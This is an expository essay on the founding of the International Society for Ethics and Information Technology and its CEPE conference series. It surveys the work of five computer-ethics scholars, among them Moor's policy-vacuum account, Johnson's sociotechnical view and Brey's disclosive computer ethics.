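# Five scholars who shaped INSEIT and the CEPE conferences: Moor, Johnson, Tavani, Brey and van den Hoven

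## The society, its conferences and the part each scholar played

The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT) is a scholarly association for computer ethics, the study of the moral questions that the design and use of computers raise, and of the policies that should govern them. It runs a conference series, Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE), which began in 1997 and now meets about every two years, and it has close ties to a journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*. Five philosophers did much of the work of building all three: James Moor of Dartmouth College, Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia, Herman Tavani of Rivier College, Philip Brey of the University of Twente, and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology. Each also proposed a way to do computer ethics. They met at the same conferences and wrote for the same journal,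 so they had many chances to respond to one another.

### The field before 1985

Computer ethics is about half a century older than INSEIT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics and engineering at MIT, founded the field in the mid-1940s. That judgement was made in hindsight, and Stahl and Ess (2015), in *20 years of ETHICOMP*, credit the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum with the argument for it. Donn Parker collected cases of computer crime and led the work on the code of professional conduct that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted in 1973. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject after he was shocked that users confided in ELIZA, his 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what they typed. According to INSEIT's *Weizenbaum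 Award*, he distinguished in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, and choosing, which takes judgement. Walter Maner named the field in the mid-1970s and published a "starter kit" for teaching it. In 1985, Moor defined the field in his essay *What Is Computer Ethics?*, and Johnson published a textbook, *Computer Ethics*.

### A conference, a journal, then a society

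Van den Hoven founded the conference series. The first CEPE took place in 1997 at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, with the backing of the ACM's special interest group on computers and society. The papers came out as a book in Rotterdam a year later, including *Ethics and the computer* (1998), a chapter on obligation and hyperreality. In *Computer Ethics*, a paper they gave at the meeting, Gotterbarn and Rogerson (1997) criticised the claim that computer ethics is unique, which they thought had become so muddled that it was harming the discipline. The debate over whether computers raise wholly new moral problems or new forms of old ones, known as the uniqueness debate, was therefore part of CEPE from the first conference.

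Two related conference series are older than CEPE. The computing and philosophy conferences that grew into the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) had met since 1986, and Bynum and Simon Rogerson had launched ETHICOMP, a conference on ethics and computing, in 1995. Ess, who was INSEIT's president at the time, and Stahl write that ETHICOMP tries to draw in computer professionals from outside the academy, while INSEIT leans towards philosophy and computer science inside universities. They add that many people attend all three conferences, and CEPE has several times met jointly with one of the others.

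According to INSEIT's *History*, the journal's founders then settled the plans for it with a representative of the publisher Kluwer at Dartmouth in the summer of 1998, during The Tangled Web, a conference Moor chaired. The same account later dates this meeting to 1999, which must be a mistake, because it then moves on to December 1998. The first issue appeared in 1999 with van den Hoven as editor in chief.

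Van den Hoven, Introna and Johnson (1999), writing with Helen Nissenbaum in *Editorial*, opened that issue by asking why information technology deserved an ethics journal when nobody had needed one for microwaves or washing machines. They answered that information technology alters people's capacity to act responsibly, reshapes political and economic institutions, and puts pressure on moral concepts such as privacy, freedom and responsibility. Existing journals on information technology, they said, did not explicitly address any of this. The editors then described two extreme positions, one holding that ethics concerns human beings and technology is irrelevant to it, the other that computers raise moral questions for which we have no guidance. They took neither side and offered the journal as a forum for the debate. Nissenbaum circulated the text by email that June, and Tripathi (2000), in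 *14.0541 ethics & IT; children teaching IT*, forwarded it to a mailing list for humanities scholars.

All five scholars contributed to the first issue. Van den Hoven and Johnson were editors, and Tavani, the book review editor, compiled an annotated bibliography. Brey wrote a paper on virtual reality, in which he held designers responsible for the values their simulated worlds promote. Moor wrote one on testing new computing policies against the moral theory of his Dartmouth colleague Bernard Gert.

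People at the Dartmouth meeting had also talked loosely about an organisation to go with the journal and the conferences. In December 1998, at the second CEPE, at the London School of Economics, van den Hoven, Johnson and a few others made a definite proposal and planned to draft a charter at CEPE 2000. Johnson sent out a call for the new association on 25 January 2000. Everyone present at CEPE 2000 could vote on the resolution, which passed, and a committee organised elections that autumn. INSEIT formally began on 1 January 2001 with its first board in place. Some accounts, including the society's home page, give the founding year as 2000, the year of the vote.

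INSEIT's founders wanted a narrower focus than computers and society in general. The *Bylaws of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology* describe the society as "distinctively devoted to normative issues", meaning questions about what people ought to do. It covers the design, distribution, use and effects of information technology, and the institutions that grow up around it. Under the bylaws, the acronym is pronounced "insight".

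### Where CEPE 2000 took place

INSEIT has published conflicting accounts of the conference that created it. Its history of the society places the conference at Dartmouth in July, but *CEPE Conferences*, its list of past meetings, places it at Boston College from 25 to 27 June.

Dartmouth is much more likely than Boston College. *Technology and the future of computer ethics* (Marturano, 2000) appeared in the proceedings, which Johnson, Moor and Tavani edited, and Lancaster University's catalogue entry for the paper has "Hanover" in the publisher field. Dartmouth is in Hanover, New Hampshire. The list of meetings is also wrong elsewhere, dating the 2019 conference to May 2017. It gives Boston College in late June for CEPE 2003 as well, so its compiler may have attached the 2003 details to the wrong year. This can be checked against a contemporary record, Tavani's announcement of the society's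 formation in the journal's December 2000 issue.

The list also omits the Rotterdam and London conferences, because it starts in 2000, and it probably omits one held at Lancaster in 2001. INSEIT counts the 2005 meeting as the sixth, which is correct only if there was a meeting in 2001. *The risks of epidemiological data mining* (2001) appeared in a Lancaster University volume titled *Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiries*, edited by Lucas Introna and Antonio Marturano, though the book could have come from a different event. If Lancaster did host the 2001 conference, the series runs as follows.

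| Year | Place | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Erasmus University, Rotterdam | |
| 1998 | London School of Economics | Proposal for a society |
| 2000 | Dartmouth College (probably) | Vote to form INSEIT |
| 2001 | Lancaster University (probably) | |
| 2003 | Boston College | |
| 2005 | University of Twente | |
| 2007 | University of San Diego | |
| 2009 | Corfu | |
| 2011 | Milwaukee | |
| 2013 | Lisbon | |
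| 2014 | Paris | |
| 2015 | Newark, Delaware | Joint with IACAP |
| 2017 | Turin | Joint with ETHICOMP |
| 2019 | Norfolk, Virginia | |
| 2021 | Hamburg | Online, joint with IACAP |
| 2023 | Chicago | |
| 2025 | Rome | |

### Who held which office

Four of the five scholars served as president of INSEIT, together covering fifteen of its first nineteen years. Johnson was the first, from 2001 to 2003. According to INSEIT's *Executive Board*, Moor followed from 2004 to 2007, Tavani from 2008 to 2011, Charles Ess from 2012 to 2015 and Brey from 2016 to 2019. Keith Miller, a professor at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, has been president since 2020. Johnson's term was a year shorter than her successors' because the original bylaws set three-year terms, which the members voted in 2002 to lengthen to four.

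The presidency was only part of what they did, and in Tavani's case perhaps the smaller part. In February 2001 Johnson appointed him and Richard Spinello as the society's first co-directors, the officers who handle membership and coordinate its activities, and they served until 2006. He co-chaired the CEPE conferences of 2000, 2003 and 2009 and co-edited four volumes of proceedings. Before any of this he had been the field's bibliographer. He published a book-length bibliography of computer ethics in 1996 and kept it up in instalments, first in the ACM group's magazine *Computers and Society* and then in *Ethics and Information Technology*, until 2013. INSEIT's *2019 Weizenbaum award* (2019) credits these lists with helping to establish computer ethics as a distinct discipline. The notice is a tribute from colleagues and reads like one, but the claim is plausible: in the mid-1990s a newcomer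 would have had trouble finding the literature at all, since it lay scattered across philosophy, law and computer science. (The notice also has his presidency ending in 2012, a year later than the list of presidents.)

Moor's most visible service before his presidency was chairing the 1998 conference where the journal took shape and editing the papers of CEPE 2000 with Johnson and Tavani. Brey's role came more in the society's second decade than in its first. His university hosted CEPE in 2005, and in 2008 he, Miller and Luciano Floridi mentored the first group of INSEIT fellows, under a scheme that pairs younger researchers with established ones.

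Van den Hoven is not on the list of presidents, but he founded the conference series and the journal before the society existed, and he was one of those who proposed the society. Editor in chief of the journal may have been a more influential post than president, since an editor in chief has a say in what a field publishes year after year, while an INSEIT president served for three or four years.

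### The Weizenbaum Award

In 2008, during Tavani's presidency, the board created an award for people who have contributed to the field through "research, service, and vision". That summer, Tavani announced in the society's newsletter that the award would carry Joseph Weizenbaum's name, with his family's permission. Weizenbaum had died in March. The award's full title is the INSEIT/Joseph Weizenbaum Award in Information and Computer Ethics. A committee of the president, a director and a board member chooses a winner every two years, and the society presents the award and $500 at the CEPE conference.

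Four of the five have received the Weizenbaum Award. INSEIT honoured Johnson for her "life-long contributions" in *Deborah Johnson is the 2015 recipient of the Weizenbaum Award* (2015). Moor received the award in 2017, the year of the joint conference in Turin, according to an outside list of winners linked from INSEIT's award page. Tavani won in 2019 and was to give his address at the conference in Norfolk. The committee chose Brey on 30 November 2022, and INSEIT announced the decision the next day. Van den Hoven is not among the winners from 2010 onwards.

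The award by itself is weak evidence of these scholars' standing. Winners must be members of INSEIT, its officers pick them, and all four had been its president, so the award is largely the society's way of thanking those who built it. Recognition from outside is better evidence. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, gave its annual award to Moor, Batya Friedman and Steve Omohundro. The institute's *Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI* (2024) presented the three as pioneers whose work had not been recognized enough. Friedman began value sensitive design, the approach that van den Hoven later took up. Van den Hoven won the World Technology Award for Ethics in 2009, along with a prize from the International Federation for Information Processing, according to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*.

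### The society since 2025

The founders have mostly handed over the running of INSEIT. In early 2025, members re-elected Miller as president and Katleen Gabriels of Maastricht University and Nikos Koutras of Curtin Law School as board members. The director is Maria Bottis of the Ionian University in Corfu, which gives the society its institutional support. None of the five sits on the board, although Tavani helped to select the fellows for 2024–2025. The Weizenbaum Award for 2025 went to Frances Grodzinsky, a computer scientist who had chaired the Corfu conference with Tavani and Bottis.

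The journal's editors have changed less. A masthead still online in 2024, *Editors*, listed van den Hoven as editor in chief, Johnson as a co-editor, Tavani as book review editor, and Brey and Moor as members of the editorial board, so all five still had roles there a quarter of a century after the first issue. Van den Hoven still appears to be editor. INSEIT lists him as the current editor, and a 2025 profile from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, describes him as "founding Editor in Chief", though that phrase would also fit someone who had stepped down.

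CEPE 2025 took place at the University of Rome Tor Vergata from 24 to 26 September, with artificial intelligence as its main theme. INSEIT's *CEPE 2025* invited papers on topics including algorithmic bias, autonomous weapons and personhood. Marturano, who had contributed to the proceedings of CEPE 2000, was one of the two organisers. In January 2026 the society revived its fellowships for 2026–2027 and called for nominations for the next Weizenbaum Award, which it will present at CEPE 2027. That conference, again on artificial intelligence, will take place in Turku, Finland, from 26 to 28 May, and submissions close on 31 December 2026. The University of Turku's *CEPE 2027* lists "What new ICT ethicists should read about old ICT ethicists" among the suggested topics.

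## Moor's policy vacuum and Johnson's textbooks

Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* is essential reading for newcomers to the field. The ten-page essay won the journal *Metaphilosophy*'s competition on computer ethics and appeared in its October 1985 issue. Moor wanted to explain why computers, as opposed to other machines, keep producing moral problems. Johnson built on his explanation in the third edition of her textbook, and in the fourth she argued that the field needed to move beyond it.

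### Moor's argument

Moor thinks *logical malleability* makes computers different. By this he means that people can shape them to do any activity that someone can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations connecting the two. A programmer can change which operations the machine goes through, and its internal states can stand for anything. Moor therefore sees no reason to regard a computer as essentially a big calculator, or to rank scientific uses above word processing. He rejects some more obvious explanations because they also apply to ordinary objects. Pencils are cheap and plentiful too, and electric can openers have also become smaller, faster and easier to use.

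The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Computers are logically malleable.
2. Logic applies everywhere, so people will put computers to use almost everywhere.
3. Use on that scale will transform many activities and institutions, meaning that it will change their basic nature or purpose.
4. These changes will leave people without adequate rules for what they can now do (a *policy vacuum*), and often without a clear idea of what they are dealing with (a *conceptual muddle*).
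5. Vacuums and muddles are the basic problems of computer ethics, so the field has great practical importance.

Step 3 is a forecast, which Moor supports by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. He says industry in England had an introduction stage in the late eighteenth century, when inventors tested and improved their machines, and a permeation stage in the nineteenth, when factories changed how people lived and institutions such as labour unions grew up in response. He thought computers had spent forty years in the introduction stage and were just entering permeation, when people start asking a different sort of question about them. Computers had counted American votes for years, and the natural question was how well they did it. In the 1984 presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while voting continued in more than half the states. People then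 had to ask what a fair election is, and whether it is acceptable for some voters to know the outcome before they vote. Moor expected the same change with money, work and education.

Moor defines a basic problem in computer ethics as one where the computer is essential to the situation and people are uncertain what to do, or even how to understand it. A burglar who steals computers from an office doesn't raise such a problem, because this is ordinary theft and everybody knows which rule applies.

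The five steps show only that computer ethics is important, not that it should be a field of its own. To show that, Moor relies on the conceptual muddles. If applying an existing moral theory were enough to find the right policy, ordinary ethicists could do the job. He thinks this is usually impossible, because somebody first has to work out what kind of thing the policy is about.

### Who owns a program?

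His example is a legislator who wants a policy to protect computer programs. The legislator must first decide what a program is, and whether it is intellectual property at all. If a program is the expression of an idea, it is traditionally protected by copyright, and if it is a process, by a patent. It may also be more like an idea or an algorithm, which nobody owns. The legislator must also decide whether the version a machine reads is a copy of the version a human reads. Moor points out that the answers settle some of the facts as well as the policy, since they determine when two programs count as the same program.

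Johnson took over the example and added another possibility, that a program is a series of mental steps. However long the program is, a person could in principle go through it in her head. Patent law does not let anyone own abstract ideas, laws of nature or mental steps. Johnson and Miller explain in *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics* that anyone who owned those steps could legally stop other people from thinking them, which would interfere with freedom of thought.

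In *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, a 1996 keynote that he published in 1998, Moor describes how copyright law changed to cover computer programs. Early in the twentieth century, somebody tried to copyright piano rolls and failed because a human could not read them. In the 1960s, programmers began to submit printouts of their programs for copyright. A human could read the printouts, but the programmers wanted to protect the version in the machine. Copyright had to be extended to cover machine-readable programs, and later programs on chips.

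In her third edition (2001), Johnson concludes that lawyers partly made software what it is by deciding that copyright applied to it, and later that patents applied to some programs. In her view, there was no correct answer for them to find. She and Moor both think that much of the moral decision has already been made by the time someone has classified the new thing.

### Three kinds of invisibility

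Moor realised that some readers would not share his vision of a computer revolution, so he gave a second argument that does not depend on it. Most of the time, nobody sees what a computer is doing. A user may know exactly what goes in and what comes out but have only a vague idea of what happens in between. Moor describes three ways in which this matters.

One is *invisible abuse*, where someone deliberately exploits the fact that nobody sees what the computer is doing. A bank's programmer noticed that rounding interest left over fractions of a cent, and he had the computer pay them into his own account. This is stealing, as with the burglar, but Moor counts it as computer ethics because the theft depends on the computer and it is unclear what policy would catch it. His other cases include an employer who uses a central computer to monitor work at every terminal, more discreetly than a sweatshop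 manager could.

Another is *invisible programming values*. Moor compares writing a program to building a house, where the specifications, however detailed, leave many decisions to the builder. According to Moor, American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, was biased towards the company's own flights and sometimes suggested one when a better flight was available. Braniff, a rival that went bankrupt for a time, sued, claiming that the bias had contributed to its troubles.

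Moor points out that even the programmer of an honest version of SABRE would have to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically, how many to show at once, and how long before and after the requested time to search, and that any answer favours somebody. Sometimes programmers make such choices without realising it. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that could produce related malfunctions but not simultaneous independent ones, which they faced in the 1979 accident. Brey later built a method around hidden values of this sort, and value sensitive design is an attempt to deal with them before anyone writes the program.

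The last is *invisible complex calculation*. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois used computers to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring areas match. The computers went through thousands of cases, which took more than a thousand hours. Anyone can inspect a given part of the calculation, but no one can practically inspect all of it. This becomes a moral problem when the military uses computers to help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because the computers may be wrong and there may be no time to check, though people deciding without them may do even worse.

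Moor wants policies about when to trust computers. He does not want to abolish invisibility, because computers are convenient precisely because nobody has to watch them work. This second argument is the safer of the two, because every case in it had already happened or was a worry in 1985.

### Old problems, new species

Johnson came to the subject through an argument with Walter Maner, who taught philosophy with her at Old Dominion University in the late 1970s. Maner believed that computers create wholly new moral problems, and Johnson disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote on the first page of the 1985 edition of her textbook that computers pose "new versions of standard moral problems and moral dilemmas". The uniqueness debate grew out of their discussions, and Tavani published an analysis of it in 2002.

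By the second edition (1994), Johnson was describing the problems as new species of old moral issues. Disputes about property are an old genus, and a dispute about owning a sequence of ones and zeros, which anyone can copy without taking it away from its owner, is a new species. Johnson thinks people would not recognise a problem as moral if its genus were unfamiliar. In the third edition she imagines creatures from outer space who look and talk like humans but sometimes behave strangely. Observers would have no grounds for calling the behaviour immoral unless it connected with something they already cared about, for instance because it killed someone or amounted to lying.

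She uses the metaphor against one of Maner's best examples. Maner argued that because computers can be adapted to almost any purpose, people are obliged to make them accessible to disabled people, and that this obligation would not exist without such a machine. Johnson replies that Maner has confused a unique technology with a unique moral situation. The obligation is the old one to help people in need when help is available, and the same reasoning supports giving everyone access to vaccines.

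Moor thought the metaphor slightly misleading because a species belongs to a fixed genus, while he held that the moral categories themselves can shift. Americans once thought of privacy mainly as protection against the government entering their homes, but after computers they thought of it largely in terms of personal information. As Moor put it, "The novelty of the species sometimes infects the genus". Johnson allows for this in her third edition, where she says that a new species may challenge the traditional categories or straddle several of them. After that concession, they differ little on uniqueness, since Johnson still denies that anyone needs a new ethical theory but Moor had not asked for one.

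### Why old rules cannot simply stretch

Johnson has some sympathy for what she calls the traditionalist account, which holds that if the problems belong to familiar kinds, the familiar rules should apply to them. In a 1991 article that Elon University quotes in its collection of predictions, she wrote that working out policies for computers means, at least in part, "extending, modifying, or adapting extant rules". But in the third edition she criticises the idea that anyone can do this mechanically.

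Her example is the cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's computer to record what the visitor does. A cookie might be like a shop assistant asking for a customer's zip code, or like a camera that watches everyone who comes into the shop. Since people often browse at home, it might also be like a camera in the living room. Each comparison implies a different rule, and the old rules do not settle which comparison to use.

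Johnson also objects on moral grounds that copying old rules means copying their faults. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, an advance excerpt from the third edition, she says that someone who always fills vacuums with traditional norms assumes the present moral world is ideal. Early programmers saw that software could be available to everyone, because copying it takes nothing from the original owner. Treating it as ordinary property meant giving up that possibility, perhaps without anyone considering it.

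In Johnson's own account, computers cause moral trouble because they change the *instrumentation* of action, meaning the physical events that take place when a person does something. Writing with a pencil moves graphite over paper, while writing on a computer changes the state of microchips, but this difference has no moral importance. However, a person alone in a room can now launch a virus with a few small finger movements and damage the work of thousands of strangers. Without the technology, the same movements would do nothing, and nobody could even have thought of the act.

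Other cases are less dramatic. A customer who pays an automated business also creates a lasting record, which the business can combine with others into a profile. Email, unlike speech, is recorded by default and lasts until someone deletes it. Johnson adds that computers often make an old possibility cheaper instead of creating a new one. For example, a company could always have filmed its staff all day, but at great expense.

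This goes a little deeper than Moor's account. Moor says that rules are missing or inadequate. Johnson explains that existing rules stop working because the people who wrote them assumed a physical world in which speech fades and a person can do only so much harm with their fingers. She kept the idea in the fourth edition, where it opens the third chapter, according to Pearson's table of contents.

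### A tag for Ada

Keith Miller contributed to the fourth edition, dated 2009, which has a new framework. Johnson draws on science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society affect each other. She takes three lessons from it. The first is that society shapes technology as much as technology shapes society. The second is that a technology is a *sociotechnical system*, made up of devices together with the people and practices that make them work, so a device cannot be understood on its own. The third is that these systems are not morally neutral.

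Johnson and Miller teach this through a hypothetical case. Kathy Pascal is the legal guardian of her mother, Ada, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and lives in a nursing home called Golden Oaks. Kathy has to decide whether to accept an administrator's suggestion to put a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, the size of a grain of rice, under Ada's skin. Sensors around the grounds would detect the tag if Ada wandered off, so the staff would not have to confine her to her room. They could also use the tag to double-check her records when giving her medicine.

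She might ask whether the tag is safe and whether it is demeaning. The authors think she can't answer the second question by considering only the tag. The answer also depends on how the staff treat Ada during the implantation, who looks at the data and what they do with it. Staff who can see every patient on a screen may visit less, and the managers may assign each of them more patients. Ada could then walk about more freely but have less human contact. Looking beyond the tag also shows what others could change. If families reject the tag as demeaning, Golden Oaks and the developers might keep the chip and alter the implantation procedure, the display or the staff training.

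The case works well as teaching because Kathy ends up with better questions, but it does not show her how to weigh the answers. If she learns that her mother would get more freedom and fewer visits, for example, the sociotechnical view gives her no way to decide which matters more. Johnson and Miller admit that the analysis is limited without ethical theory, which they leave to their next chapter.

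### Johnson's objections to Moor

In the same chapter, Johnson and Miller criticize Moor's theory. They call it the standard account because most of the field had accepted its outlines by then, and they conclude that it is insufficient, though not wrong.

Johnson and Miller object that the standard account fits any new technology. When employers began testing urine for drugs, it was unclear whether this was like a supervisor watching an assembly line or like someone watching employees at home. That was a policy vacuum with a conceptual muddle, but it didn't involve computers. Moor had already granted in the 1998 paper that medicine has policy vacuums too, for example over what to do with brain-dead patients. He argued that computer ethics differs because it has so many and will keep getting more, since computers are logically malleable. Johnson herself had written in 2001 that malleability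 was perhaps the most important thing about computers, but it is missing from the summary of the standard account that she and Miller criticise. With that premise restored, Moor can reply that computers raise more problems, and over a wider range, than other technologies do. That seems enough to justify a separate field, as a common enough disease justifies a separate clinic, though it would not show that the problems differ in kind.

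Johnson and Miller next complain that Moor looks only at the moment when a technology is introduced, which is hard to reconcile with his text. He expects activities to change and vacuums to appear in the permeation stage, which comes after introduction. Computers had counted votes for years before the 1984 election. Johnson and Miller add that societies sometimes fill a vacuum with a bad policy, which then needs criticism, but Moor's definition already includes cases where "existing policies seem inadequate". In 1998 he also said that the cycle of clarifying concepts and revising policies may have to repeat as new consequences become known.

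The complaint is still partly right, however. By Moor's test, a basic problem involves uncertainty, but people who grew up with a system may feel none, however much it shapes their lives. His discussion of invisibility only partly addresses this. Brey (2000), in *Method in Computer Ethics*, had already proposed a way to find the values embedded in such systems.

Finally, they say that emphasizing newness makes technology seem to arrive ready-made, as if society could only accept or reject it. They point out that the first Apple computers depended on two talented people, but also on the garage's location near Hewlett-Packard and a local shop that bought the first batch. They also describe how Facebook's users forced it to drop Beacon, a feature that showed users' purchases to their friends.

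This is the most damaging of the three objections to Moor, although his discussion of SABRE counts against it, because there he describes designers making choices that they could have made differently. His main argument is more vulnerable, because he writes that malleability "assures" that computers will spread and that their spread "will bring about" the revolution, without mentioning anyone who pays for anything, refuses anything or passes a law. Even when Moor turns to design, he concentrates on the programmer and says little about who decides what the programmer should build.

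### Would the field disappear?

In 1999 Johnson had made a more radical suggestion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as "a picture of computer ethics in which computer ethics as such disappears". Computer ethics and ordinary ethics would become the same thing. This fits her genus-and-species view, because people who are used to the new species have less reason to keep it in a separate field. Ethicists also can't ignore computers once most of what people do involves them.

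*The role of metaethics and the future of computer ethics*, a reply to this prediction, accepts that it may stop making sense to talk of computer ethics as a separate field, but denies that the subject will simply turn into ordinary ethics.

In 2009 Johnson and Miller described the ethics of information technology as a lively subfield of ethics, so by her own account it had not dissolved after ten years. It still has not, given that CEPE met in 2025 to discuss artificial intelligence. So far Moor's expectation that new policy vacuums would keep appearing has held up better. Johnson may yet be right about the other half of her prediction, since one can now hardly write about the ethics of work, war or medicine without writing about computers.

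### Later work on AI

In 2006 Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which he describes again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). *Ethical impact agents* merely have good or bad effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. *Implicit* agents have safety built in, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. *Explicit* agents can work out what to do from ethical principles, and *full* agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents and argues that a machine might not need consciousness to do ethics well, just as a computer does not need it to play good chess. He died on 11 September 2024, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*,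 and received his Future of Life Award posthumously.

Johnson is less willing to call a machine an agent. In 2006 she argued that computer systems are not moral agents, because they have no mental states and therefore no intentions. She still counted them as moral entities rather than neutral objects, because designers build purposes into them and users act through them. More recently she has written about AI with the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio. "Ethical AI Is Not about AI", their 2023 article, applies the lesson of the nursing-home case that the people and institutions around a device matter as much as the device.

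## Brey on hidden values and Tavani's step-by-step method

Moor used the SABRE case to show that a program can favour somebody without its users or even its programmers noticing. In 2000 Brey made the search for such cases a distinct approach, *disclosive computer ethics*. Tavani later made it part of a procedure that students can follow.

### What mainstream computer ethics misses

In *Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2000) starts with how most people in the field work. They pick a practice that is already controversial, such as hacking or software theft, describe it, clarify the concepts, and apply moral principles to reach a verdict and perhaps a policy. Brey does not object to this method, but he thinks it leaves out two things.

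Brey calls a practice *morally opaque* if it matters morally but nobody is arguing about it. Some practices are opaque because few people know about them, as was the case with the monitoring of internet users in 2000. Others are familiar but look harmless. Users know what a search engine does, for example, but few suspect that the order of the results raises a moral question.

The other omission is the technology itself, which ethicists usually take as given when they ask what people may do with it. Brey borrows from the political theorist Langdon Winner the idea that artefacts work rather like laws, since they constrain behaviour and provide a framework for public order. If that is right, people can criticise a design before anyone uses it, much as they can criticise a bill before it becomes law.

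Brey proposes studying a technology in two stages. In the first, the researcher considers one value, defined only in loose, common-sense terms, and reaches a tentative conclusion about whether the technology tends to undermine or sustain it. In the second, the researcher uses moral theory to reach a more exact evaluation and work out what to do in response.

Brey keeps theory out at the start because someone who rejects the theory can dismiss the finding along with it, and because theoretical vocabulary may carry assumptions that influence what the researcher observes. He admits that nobody can look for moral importance without some prior idea of what is important, but he thinks common sense is enough. A design deserves a closer look if it reduces people's privacy or distributes power unequally, in the ordinary meaning of those words.

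He suggests starting with four values:

- **Justice** means that nobody suffers an unfair disadvantage, especially in basic goods such as rights, opportunities and income.
- **Autonomy** is the ability to form one's own goals and act on them.
- **Democracy** requires that everyone can influence political decisions and that the powerful are accountable.
- **Privacy** is control over one's exposure to others.

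Brey chose these because nearly everyone accepts them, however much people disagree about what they require. He does not regard the list as complete.

### A search engine in two stages

Brey's own example is the effect of search engines on informational privacy, which he loosely defines as people's control over the disclosure of information about themselves. He doesn't say which features are at fault, but two candidates are obvious. A search for a person's name gathers onto one page items that were once scattered in places where few would have looked, and that person has no say in it. The company running the search engine may also record what its users search for. The first stage therefore ends with the tentative finding that search engines tend to undermine privacy.

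In the second stage, researchers have to settle whether this is wrong, and why. If each item was already public, it is not obvious that collecting them takes away any privacy. Researchers ought to be able to answer that question with a theory of privacy, but Brey expects that they will sometimes have to extend the theory first. They can then draw up guidelines for how companies should design search engines and how governments should regulate them.

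The same technology also raises questions of justice. In a paper they first gave at the 1998 CEPE conference, Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that search algorithms favour popular sites on broad subjects over specialised ones, and the powerful over the less powerful. Common-sense intuitions conflict here, because ranking by popularity may seem unfair to a small site but also resembles a vote. Brey's method allows for this conflict because in the first stage the analyst only has to find an inequality with no immediate justification. Theories of justice then help the analyst decide whether it is unjust.

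Brey divides the research into three levels. At the *disclosure level*, computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers should ideally work together, because the work requires understanding both the algorithm and how people and institutions use it. At the *theoretical level*, philosophers develop moral theory and can work alone. At the *application level*, they apply moral theory to the findings from the disclosure level. This takes mostly philosophical skill, but they also need a solid grasp of the law and the technology, or colleagues who have it.

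Some subjects don't need disclosure. In his companion paper on method, Brey gives the example of anonymous speech online. Everybody can already see what the practice is and why people object to it, so almost all the work is in weighing the arguments.

### Can a machine contain a value?

The approach depends on the idea that a technology can have values built into it. Many people deny this and accept what Brey calls the *neutrality thesis*, that an artefact's consequences depend entirely on how people use it. A hammer can drive nails, kill someone, flatten dough or hold down paper, and it is hard to name one effect that all these uses share.

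Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, replies that a built-in consequence need not appear in every use. He takes the example of a petrol car. People commute in cars, race them and drive taxis, but a car can also be a museum piece, a shelter from the rain or a barricade. Brey calls driving uses *central*, because they are frequent and accepted and are the reason why manufacturers go on making cars. The others are *peripheral*, since nobody would build cars just to have barricades. In all the central uses the car burns fuel, pollutes, makes noise and moves at least one person at high speed. (Brey's list of central uses also includes "hit jobs", presumably by oversight. It does his argument no harm, because a contract killer's car burns as much fuel as anyone else's.)

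To avoid making technology too deterministic, Brey claims only a strong tendency, which holds in typical uses and settings unless someone takes extraordinary steps. A driver could, for example, fit a device that captures the exhaust gases. He also concedes that the hammer is a good example for the other side. Simple hand tools have few consequences of their own, while machines that act by themselves and structures such as bridges and canals have many.

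An *embedded value* is a built-in tendency to promote or harm a value across a technology's central uses. Software that contains spyware passes personal data to outsiders whenever people use it normally, so harm to privacy is one of its embedded disvalues. Brey does not claim that such software does wrong or deserves blame, and he cites Johnson's 2006 argument about moral agency on this point.

### The low overpass

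Brey adapts his hardest case from Winner. An overpass 180 centimetres high blocks all taller vehicles, wherever it is built. If it crosses the main road from a city to an island, and the city's cars fit under it but its buses do not, it also keeps buses off the island. If most white residents own cars and most black residents depend on buses, it lets most white residents through and keeps most black residents out. The same overpass has different effects in each case because its surroundings differ.

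Winner presented the case as history, writing that Robert Moses, the New York planner, had built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep poor and black people away from the beaches. Other scholars dispute this. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the parkways were closed to buses and commercial traffic anyway. Brey's version is hypothetical, so it doesn't depend on the story about Moses being true. But the dispute still matters to his theory. If a law already kept buses out, the bridges excluded few additional people while the law lasted, so a researcher has to know the traffic rules as well as the height of the bridges.

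This makes it somewhat harder to accept Brey's statement that people can study embedded values "largely or wholly independently of actual uses". Nobody could find the racial effect by measuring the overpass. Brey also takes a classification of three kinds of bias from Batya Friedman and Nissenbaum. Designers may bring a bias with them, as when loan software marks down applicants with ethnic surnames. A technical limit may create one, as when a small screen gives an advantage to whatever comes first. The third kind *emerges* when a system moves to a setting its designers did not expect, and, as with the overpass, nobody could find it by examining the system alone. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions works badly in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read. It seems better to say that the value belongs to the machine in its usual setting, which Brey's more careful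 definition allows, and which is close to what Johnson means by a sociotechnical system.

### Only Brey's preferences?

*Disclosive computer ethics?*, a reply to Brey published in *Computers and Society* in 2007, argues that his approach "simply shifts the focus" of mainstream computer ethics towards issues he considers important. This criticism has some merit, because a researcher who looks for harm to four values will tend to find it and overlook harm to others.

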